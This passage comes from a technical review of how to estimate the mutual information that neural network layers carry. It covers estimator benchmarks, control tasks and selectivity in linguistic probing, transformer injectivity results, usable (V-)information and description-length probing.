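| InfoNCE | 5.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| MINDE-C | 28.90 | 7.81 | 99.58 | 50.08 |
| MINDE-J | 14.27 | 7.82 | 103.14 | 30.91 |

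Extra data hardly changes the critics' estimates, which stay below 10 nats when the true value is 128. MINDE gets much closer with 100,000 samples, but it overestimates severely with 1,000, and MINDE-C returned 360 nats with 100. WKL's estimate of 60.73 nats is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 24 nats.

McAllester and Stratos's theorem implies that no guaranteed lower bound could certify more than 28 nats from 100,000 samples. MINDE can exceed that limit because it offers no guarantee, but it can also overestimate, as when MINDE-J returned 288 nats on another 64-dimensional distribution whose true value was 128. MINDE-C's estimate drops from 99.58 to 50.08 nats between the two columns, although the dependence between the variables is identical in both. Foresti and colleagues attribute the drop to the sharp edges of the uniform distribution, where the score is hard for a network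 to learn.

#### Digits and image embeddings

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the benchmark used 50,000 same-class pairs. When the true value was the full 2.3 nats, the error was 0.40 nats for MINE, 0.51 for MINDE-C and 1.36 for NWJ. With brightness pairing and a true value of 5 nats, MINDE-C was more accurate than MINE, with an error of 0.93 nats against 2.30, and NWJ's error was 3.49. InfoNCE and the nearest-neighbour methods exceeded the time limit on raw pixels.

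The test most like probing a hidden layer used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Foresti and colleagues passed the photographs through a trained image network and estimated the mutual information between the resulting vectors. With 16-dimensional vectors and a true value of 2.3 nats, the error was 0.01 nats for MINE and InfoNCE, 0.02 for NWJ and 0.00 for KSG. With 512 dimensions, MINE, InfoNCE and NWJ were still within 0.03 nats. Estimation had failed completely on the raw photographs.

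These errors of about 1% are encouraging for measuring class information in a late layer. But a network trained on images maps each class to its own region, which makes the critic's task easy. The vectors can't carry more information than the photographs they come from, so the estimators failed on raw pixels even though the information was there.

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case, and their results support this. KSG takes little compute and was the most accurate on the 16-dimensional vectors. Critics work in high dimensions as long as the information is low and easy to find. Only the generative methods and WKL came near 128 nats, but WKL did so erratically and MINDE needed a large sample.

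### Tests of consistency

An estimate can also be checked against the laws of mutual information when the true value is unknown. Song and Ermon proposed three such tests:

- **Independence:** if the two variables are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- **Data processing:** adding a processed copy of a variable to the original should leave the estimate unchanged.
- **Additivity:** two independent copies of the same pair of variables should give twice the estimate for one.

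The data-processing and additivity tests use MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a whole image as one variable and its top rows as the other. The data-processing test duplicates the image and adds a second copy of the top rows, with three fewer of them. These additions contain no new information, so the ratio of the new estimate to the original should be 1. The additivity test uses two unrelated images, each with its own top rows, so the estimate for both together should be twice the estimate for one.

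The estimators were InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE, which all train critics, and a generative method that trains separate models of each variable and of the pair. The three critic-based estimators passed the independence test, and the generative method failed it. InfoNCE and SMILE also passed the data processing test, but MINE failed it on MNIST, possibly for numerical reasons, and the generative method failed it on CIFAR-10. On the additivity test, the generative method was always close to the correct ratio of 2, while the critic-based estimators came close only when the second variable was a very small part of the image. Their ratio fell towards 1 as more rows became visible.

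A ratio of 1 means that the second image added nothing to the estimate. InfoNCE must give this ratio once a single image takes it to its ceiling. For critics in general, Song and Ermon suggest saturation and the starting weights as possible causes. A critic's estimates may therefore stop rising while the information continues to rise, so when the information is high, two layers with equal estimates may carry different amounts.

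Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, because an estimator that always returned half the true value would pass all three tests. But Song and Ermon note that an estimator wrong by a constant factor would still be useful for many purposes, since it would rank layers correctly.

### When a few hundred samples are enough

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) describes a three-part procedure meant to detect its own failures.

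The stopping rule decides when to end a critic's training. With limited data, the estimate on the training examples keeps rising and passes the true value without any visible change in the curve. The estimate on held-out examples rises, peaks and then collapses. The rule picks the point where the held-out estimate peaks and reports the training estimate from that point.

Reporting the training value departs from the usual practice of reporting the held-out value. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is too low on average, because the critic fits new examples less well than a critic trained on them would. Their argument shows that the training value should be higher, but not that it is correct, and the result is no longer a lower bound. The support for the rule comes from their simulations, where it gave estimates closer to the true value.

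The second part checks for bias that depends on the amount of data. The procedure divides the sample into $\gamma$ equal subsets, for $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, makes an estimate from each subset, and plots the average estimate against $\gamma$. If the points lie close to a straight line, extending the line to $\gamma=0$ predicts the estimate for unlimited data. The procedure measures the curvature and drops the largest values of $\gamma$ until the remaining points are close enough to a straight line. If five or fewer values remain, it returns a failure instead of an estimate.

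The final step is to increase the size of the critic's embeddings until the estimate stops rising. These embeddings are the vectors into which a separable critic converts each variable.

In the main test, ten pairs of hidden Gaussian variables shared 4 bits of mutual information, and two fixed random networks expanded each side to 500 dimensions. The procedure estimated $4.1\pm0.2$ bits from 256 samples and $3.7\pm0.1$ bits from 16,384. The second estimate is 0.3 bits below the true value, or three times the stated error. That error comes from the scatter around the fitted line, so it leaves out any bias that more data would not remove.

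The success with 256 samples depended on there being only ten hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden pairs, the procedure recovered only part of the information even from around 100,000 samples. It also fell far short with 500 pairs. They conclude that estimation succeeds when the dependence has a low-dimensional description, the critic is flexible enough to find it, and the sample is large enough to cover that description, even if it doesn't cover the full space.

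A class label meets the first condition, since separating ten classes takes at most nine dimensions. For a target such as another layer's activation vector, nobody knows the relevant dimension in advance.

Even with ten hidden variables, InfoNCE and SMILE were inaccurate when the true mutual information was high. When it was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7, the maximum possible with its batch size of 128, and SMILE overestimated badly as the sample grew. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the embeddings and penalises embeddings that are too precise stayed close to 8.

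The image results agree with those of Foresti and colleagues. On noisy same-class digits, the estimate from 16,384 pairs was $3.13\pm0.12$ bits, and the true value is about 3.32. When a critic and its image network were trained together from scratch on CIFAR photographs, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When the critic received the output of a frozen, pretrained network, the estimate settled quickly and hardly depended on sample size. With 100 classes, it settled far below the class entropy of 6.64 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of some classes, which would mean that the true value is not 6.64 bits.

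### Checking an estimate for a real layer

The same ideas can be turned into checks on any probe or critic before one trusts its estimate for a particular layer. The easiest is to shuffle the targets across examples, retrain, and estimate again. The true value is now zero, so a clearly positive estimate means that something is wrong. In the benchmark, the 16-dimensional CIFAR vectors with unrelated partners would have exposed MINDE-J at once, since it returned 4.06 nats where the truth was zero. (A control task, which the next section describes, differs in that its random labels can be memorised.)

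Shuffling labels individually can hide leakage between the training and test sets, because it destroys the similarity of labels within a document. Giving each document the labels of another document, while keeping the original split, can detect this leakage, because a probe that recognises documents will then score above zero.

An estimator that always returns zero passes the shuffling check, so one must also test whether an estimator detects information that is present. On the 16-dimensional CIFAR vectors, for example, WKL's error equalled the true value at every level, as if it had returned zero each time.

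We can test an estimator on a real layer by constructing labels about which the layer carries a known amount of information. We choose a random direction in activation space, label each example by whether its activations lie above or below the median in that direction, and then flip 10% of the labels at random. The activations determine the original labels exactly, so the layer carries 0.531 bits about each label after the random flipping, as in the earlier example of the binary unit. A probe trained on these labels should give an estimate of nearly that amount.

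A linear probe will find this planted label easily, so a harder label is a more informative test. One can choose two directions and set the label to 1 when an example is above the median in exactly one of them. After the same 10% of flips, the true mutual information is the entropy of the resulting labels minus 0.469 bits. Success shows only that the probe can find information in this form, and the real target may be encoded in a form that is harder to read.

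The last check is whether the estimate is stable as the data grow. MINDE-C would have failed it in the 8-nat test, where its estimate fell from 28.9 to 7.8 nats between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested a critic with 16 hidden units per layer on a spiral-shaped distortion with a true value of 1.02 nats. The estimate was $0.69\pm0.04$, although the curvature was well within their limit. With 256 hidden units per layer, the estimate was $0.99\pm0.05$. InfoNCE's estimate in the 8-nat test was also stable but wrong, moving only from 5.92 to 5.95 nats as the sample grew from about 3,000 to 100,000. One should therefore repeat the estimate with a larger probe or critic as well as with more data, and for InfoNCE with a larger batch.

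## Should the probe be simple or as strong as possible?

A larger probe often gives a higher estimate. Since the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, a higher expected value on new data is closer to the true value, and there seems to be no reason to limit the probe's capacity. Many researchers still prefer linear probes because they worry that a strong probe performs computation that the network has not done. The two positions developed in 2019 and 2020, in a dispute over how to probe language models for grammar.

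### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy at part-of-speech tagging means that the representation contains linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned to tag. If the representation keeps every word of the sentence in some form, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, so high accuracy is weak evidence about what the network computes.

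Their remedy was to give the probe a second task whose labels the network cannot have already learned. For each word in the vocabulary, they randomly drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags and assigned it to every occurrence of the word. For example, "the" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so the two tasks have a similar mix of labels. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance correct guesses on the rest.

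Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, using hand-annotated English sentences from the Penn Treebank. The hidden layers of their probes had 1,000 units unless the table gives another number. All values are percentages or differences between percentages.

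| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points, so the small improvement in tagging may come from the probe's greater capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered tagging accuracy but lowered control accuracy by 12 points. Training on fewer sentences also made the probes more selective, as expected if a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the probe with one hidden layer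 had a selectivity of 4.1.

Hewitt and Liang still saw a use for nonlinear probes. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task gave each vocabulary word a random rule: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix. But the selectivity of the probe with a hidden layer was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random rules than on real grammar. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless accepted that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax, and suggested using a nonlinear probe in such cases while tuning it for selectivity.

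Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe may be able to identify the word more easily there and predict the tag from it. Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. With a one-hidden-layer probe, selectivity was 1.6 on this network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer, but accuracy was 97.1% and 97.0%, so accuracy alone would suggest that training added nothing.

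The mutual information between the representation and the control labels is high, even though those labels did not exist when the network was trained. If the activations determine the word, and the word determines its control label, then the activations carry all the information there is about that label. Differences in control accuracy between probes therefore reflect how well each probe can map a word's identity to an arbitrary label, not how much the network has learned about the labels.

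### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues replied that learning to predict the target from the activations is the same as finding the information in them, so "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" are not competing explanations. On new examples, a probe's expected loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid H)$, so the probe cannot add information about the target. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, restricting the probe can only widen the approximation gap.

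They also objected to the control task. It removes ambiguity by giving each word the same label everywhere, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no learned weights solves the task as well as anything can, by returning the training-set label for known words and the most common label for new ones. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that memorise badly, but much of linguistic competence is memory, most obviously in learning words.

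The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe had detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself, which would make it a less faithful measure of the representation. But Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that this probe was more accurate overall, so relying on the simpler one would mislead more often.

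*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later tested a probe that prompts the language model instead of classifying its activations. The probe scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels exclude any contribution from the representation, as control tasks assume.

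### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that a probe's result needs a baseline. They left the labels alone and degraded the representation instead. A control function $c$ takes the activations as input and returns something less informative, so the data processing inequality guarantees that $I(c(H);Y)\le I(H;Y)$. The gain is the difference:

$$\text{gain}=I(H;Y)-I(c(H);Y)=H(Y\mid c(H))-H(Y\mid H).$$

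It equals the information that the representation adds for an observer who already has $c(H)$. To estimate it, one trains a probe $q$ on the representation and another, $q_c$, on the control, then subtracts the first loss from the second. As in the comparison of two layers, the approximation gaps do not cancel. With $G$ for the gap of $q$ and $G_c$ for that of $q_c$,

$$\mathrm{CE}(q_c)-\mathrm{CE}(q)=\text{gain}+G_c-G.$$

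The estimated gain can therefore be negative, as in the Basque example.

Pimentel and colleagues used two control functions that removed context by replacing the vector multilingual BERT computes for a word in its sentence with one that depends on the word alone. One used fastText vectors, and the other used one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary word and encode only which word it is. The gain is then the information that context adds to the word. The experiments covered eleven languages, again keeping the best of 50 probes for each loss. Besides parts of speech, they tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The table gives the estimated gains in bits.

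| Language | Training words for part of speech | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
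| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five languages, and was at most 9% of the label entropy. In the other six it was negative, although for Telugu it rounds to zero. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in every language. It was largest in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label entropy, and was below 5% in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part of speech is a poor test of what contextual representations contain, because the word alone usually determines it.

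The two part-of-speech columns should be nearly identical. A one-hot vector identifies the word, and so does a fastText vector if no two words share one. In principle, both controls carry the same information about the tag, so the true gain over each is the same. But the estimates for Tamil differ by 1.1 bits, about a third of the label entropy. A probe on one-hot vectors must learn each word's tag separately and learns nothing about words missing from its 6,329 training examples, whereas fastText places similar words near one another. So the estimate from even the best of 50 strong probes can be far from the true value, and how far depends on how the information is arranged.

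### Why a sentence's embeddings carry as much as the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues recommended strong probes for estimating mutual information, then proved a theorem that undermines this measurement. The network computes a sequence of vectors $f(X)$ from the sentence $X$ alone, so the vectors cannot carry more information about $Y$ than the sentence does. The theorem assumes that different sentences produce different vectors. The map $f$ is then invertible and, as with any invertible layer, $I(f(X);Y)=I(X;Y)$.

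To support this premise, Pimentel and colleagues argued that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so vectors drawn at random would coincide with probability zero. This argument makes the premise plausible but does not prove it, because a network's vectors are not drawn at random. A network could map every sentence to the zero vector even with uncountably many vectors available. Pimentel and colleagues also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

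Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in transformers that read from left to right and have smooth components, two different prompts produce the same last-token vector only for a set of weights with volume zero. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, this setting can reduce the network to its word and position vectors. If they differ earlier, it can make an attention head, the component that copies information between positions, look at the first difference.

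The context length is finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the set of weights that give the same representation to both prompts in any pair still has volume zero. Random initial weights avoid this set with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into the set, so trained weights also avoid it with probability one. One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words the same input vector.

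This theorem does not cover BERT, which uses context from both directions. Left-to-right models complicate word-level probing in a different way, because the vector at a word depends only on the text up to that word. The vector for "love" in "love is blind", for example, cannot reflect the words that follow. A single word's vector therefore carries at most the information in the text so far, and only the whole sequence of vectors, or the vector at the last token, can carry as much information as the complete sentence.

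Tests on trained models support the premise. Besides comparing 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest last-token vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no identical vectors among up to 343 billion pairs per model. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's vectors at all positions. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until the resulting vector matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

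#### Finite precision

The theorem assumes real numbers, but networks store numbers with a limited number of bits. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) searched models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families for pairs of prompts with identical activations, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. There were none at 16 bits per number or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values per activation, produced 1,713 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used one scale for a whole layer, so a few extreme activations could make the steps coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical pairs when they stored the weights in 4 bits, but the activations could still take many more than 16 values.

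The premise must fail for very long prompts. The last-token vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. This loses information about $Y$ only if the prompts that share a vector occur in the data and differ in what they imply about $Y$. Almost all of the possible prompts are gibberish that never occurs, so for ordinary text the equality should be very nearly exact.

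#### What a perfect probe would measure

If $I(H;Y)=I(X;Y)$, the result of a perfect probe does not depend on the network. A trained transformer and one with random weights would give the same number, as would any two layers that keep the inputs distinct. The gain over a control that keeps only the word is then the information that a sentence adds about the tag once the word is known, which is a property of the language, such as English or Tamil. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representations.

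Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that strong probes are better for estimating mutual information, but their argument also shows that mutual information is often the wrong quantity for comparing language models. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know, for example, whether a network has worked out a word's part of speech or merely retained the word. Selectivity responds to that difference but does not measure information. Pimentel and colleagues ended by recommending that the field study how easily a probe can extract the information, an idea that *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) and other work have since made precise.

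The theorem doesn't apply when a layer maps different inputs to the same activations. Ten binary units, for example, have only 1,024 possible states, so how much information they carry about a target depends on which differences between inputs the network preserves. In such a layer, the strongest available probe measures a property of the network.

### Are the two criteria equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. A probe's loss equals $H(Y)-I(H;Y)+G$, so a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a small gap $G$, and they identify the small gap with a probe that has learned the task. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't refute the reply of Pimentel and colleagues, because a probe that learns the task better only tightens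 the lower bound on $I(H;Y)$.

Their second argument concerns errors. Measure selectivity in losses instead of accuracies, with $Y_t$ for the random label, $q_t$ for the probe trained on it and $G_t$ for that probe's gap. If the random labels are independent of the representation, then

$$\mathrm{CE}(q_t)-\mathrm{CE}(q)=I(H;Y)+\big[H(Y_t)-H(Y)\big]+G_t-G.$$

The bracket does not depend on the probe. The remaining error, $G_t-G$, has the same form as the error $G_c-G$ in the estimated gain. If the control function is also perfectly random, so that its output carries no information about the target, the two criteria differ only by terms that depend on the randomisation and the label frequencies. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore consider randomising the labels equivalent to randomising the representation.

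Neither of the original controls meets these conditions. If Hewitt and Liang's labels were independent of the representation, no probe could do better on new text than always giving the most common label, yet a linear probe reached 71%. When the activations determine the word, the control label has no remaining uncertainty, and the difference in losses becomes

$$\mathrm{CE}(q_t)-\mathrm{CE}(q)=-H(Y\mid H)+G_t-G.$$

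The first term is the same for every probe, so choosing the most selective probe means maximising $G_t-G$, which rewards failure on the control task as much as success on the real one. The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues aren't random, since they preserve the word and therefore most of the information about its tag. Each of their two probes also had to minimise its own loss, so they never rewarded a probe for doing badly on the control.

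The experiment behind the claimed agreement is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings for English, French and Spanish by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations between the two criteria, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They call these correlations high because they are similar to those between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those were only between 0.06 and 0.18. The figures suggest that the choice between accuracy and loss can reorder probes almost completely, and they give little support for using either criterion in place of the other. The derivation shows only that both criteria contain a difference between two unknown gaps.

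### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Zhu, write that the debate "may seem to have gone quiet" but that its questions have returned under other names. They treat the amount of information and the ease of extracting it as different things to study, and see no need to settle on one kind of probe.

Their own proposal removes the labels that a probe might learn from. They train the language model further with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Two versions of the model OLMo-2 were trained on the same responses and random rewards. In the best of 16 runs, the later version's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier version's rose from 2.5% to 9.5%. The average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 percentage points. Because the method changes the network's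 weights, it measures what further training can bring out rather than what a frozen layer contains.

The same problem has appeared in causal analysis, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by altering its activations and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The analyst needs a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables, and usually assumes that it is linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different hidden activations, which is also the premise of the equal-information theorem. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with randomly initialised language models on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Pimentel,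 a co-author, argued in 2020 for using the most powerful probe available, but he and his colleagues now conclude that causal analysis has no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity without the restriction to linear maps.

By 2026 it was common to treat this as several separate questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires. They give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. A stone's colour can be computed from whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player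 has, but the combination is nonlinear, like the earlier target that is 1 when two bits differ. A strong probe could recover either description of the board, so the linear probe reveals the network's own format only because it is weak.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe. The controls have also become more varied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Since states from early positions succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. A second shuffles the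 true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports selectivity for synthetic sequence tasks, using a control that shuffles labels between whole sequences. The control probes stayed at the baseline, about 50% for a two-valued target, while the real probes came close to 100%. This control can expose leakage, but it reveals little about the probe's capacity because, unlike random word tags, the shuffled labels give the probe no rule that applies to new data. The paper also repeats a key analysis with a nonlinear probe that has a hidden layer. This probe scored 96.9% where the linear probe scored 96.1%, and 52.5% in a case where the linear probe scored only 56.0%, so the linear restriction did not cause the low score.

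## How can one measure information that is easy to extract?

In the earlier example, the layer holds two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and the target $Y=a$ XOR $b$ is 1 when they differ. The layer carries one bit of information about the target, but a linear probe can't extract any of it. The probe computes a score $z=w_1a+w_2b+w_0$, and its loss is $\log_2(1+e^{z})$ when the target is 0 and $\log_2(1+e^{-z})$ when it is 1. For any weights, the scores for 00 and 11 have the same sum as the scores for 01 and 10, so the four exponents average to zero. Because the loss is a convex function of the exponent, the average loss is at least $\log_2(1+e^0)=1$ bit, which the probe could achieve by ignoring the activations.

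Now suppose the next layer keeps both bits and adds a unit $d=\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Then $a+b-2d$ equals the target. The loss of a linear probe with the score $k(a+b-2d-\tfrac12)$ approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the probe extracts the whole bit. The mutual information is one bit at both layers, but it is easier to extract at the later one.

### Usable information

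Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that registers this change. Choose a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor $f$ takes either an activation vector $h$ or no input, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability distribution over the target. The $\mathcal V$-entropies are the lowest expected losses that the family can reach or approach without the activations and with them:

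$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\log\frac{1}{f[\varnothing](y)},\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\log\frac{1}{f[h](y)}.$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H).$$

The family must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family outputs a distribution for some input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. Linear classifiers meet the condition because setting their weights to zero leaves only the constants. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative and is zero when the activations and the target are independent.

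Usable information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor. An ordinary family of classifiers includes one that outputs the class frequencies whatever the activations are, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=H(Y)$. Usable information then lies between zero and the mutual information, and enlarging the family never lowers it. For linear classifiers, it is 0 bits at the first layer of the example and 1 bit at the second.

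Processing can therefore increase usable information, although the data processing inequality means it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted version has as much mutual information with the message's topic as the plain version. But a program that classifies ordinary text can extract almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Mao and colleagues apply the same idea to arithmetic problems. A problem determines its answer, so training cannot increase the mutual information between them, but it can make the answer easier to extract from the network's representation of the problem.

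Usable information is also asymmetric. In the first layer of the example, a linear probe extracts 0 bits about the XOR from the pair. In the other direction, a linear classifier given only the XOR can narrow the four possible pairs down to two, so it extracts 1 of the pair's 2 bits.

The choice of family needs more care when the target is continuous. If the predictors are linear and output a Gaussian with variance fixed at one half, the loss in nats is the squared error plus a constant, so usable information equals the target's variance times the $R^2$ of linear regression. Xu and colleagues list this as a special case. But this usable information can exceed the mutual information, because the family cannot match the target's spread without the activations. For example, if the target is Gaussian with variance 100 and the activations explain half of that variance, the mutual information is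 0.35 nats but the usable information is 50 nats. Changing the target's units from metres to millimetres would multiply the usable information by a million and leave the mutual information unchanged. A family that also fits the variance avoids this.

The measure comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose every log probability that the family assigns lies between $-B$ and $B$, and write $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ for the value computed by minimising both losses on a sample of $N$ examples. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

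$$\big|\hat I_{\mathcal V}-I_{\mathcal V}\big|\ \le\ 4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and no probability below 0.001, the last term is 0.38 nats, which is loose, but nothing in the formula grows exponentially with the information. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved still stands, since this guarantee needs a family of limited complexity and concerns that family's own entropies. It also assumes that training finds the best predictor, which holds for linear classifiers but not for neural networks in general.

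One can also do the same subtraction for a single example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this pointwise version and notes that it can be negative. For the unit that agrees with a fair label 90% of the time, each agreement contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5)=0.85$ bits and each disagreement contributes $\log_2(0.1/0.5)=-2.32$ bits. Their weighted average is 0.531 bits, as before.

### What counts as bias

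The approximation gap arises both from the limits of the probe's family and from training that fails to find the best probe in that family. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) points out that a probe scored by cross-entropy estimates the information usable by its own family. The family's limits are then part of the definition of usable information, and only the shortfall from training is an error. In the XOR example, a linear probe's estimate of 0 bits has a bias of −1 bit for mutual information but no bias for linearly usable information.

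When the target is $I_{\mathcal V}$ for linear classifiers, more training data or a better optimiser brings a probe's estimate closer to it. Temperature scaling does too, and the probe stays linear because its scores are only multiplied by a constant. Adding a hidden layer, however, changes the quantity being estimated. A linear probe that stopped training early or had too few examples still gives a biased estimate of linearly usable information.

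### Description length

Usable information doesn't measure how many examples the probe needs. For example, on the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe's final loss doesn't show how long it took to memorise the list. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring this effort too. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they had agreed on a trained probe in advance, each label would take $\log_2 1/q(y\mid h)$ bits, which is the probe's loss. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

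The online code avoids sending the probe at all:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block's labels with a uniform code, at $\log_2 C$ bits each for $C$ classes.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

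If the blocks end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=N$, and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2 C+\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_n\mid h_n)}.$$

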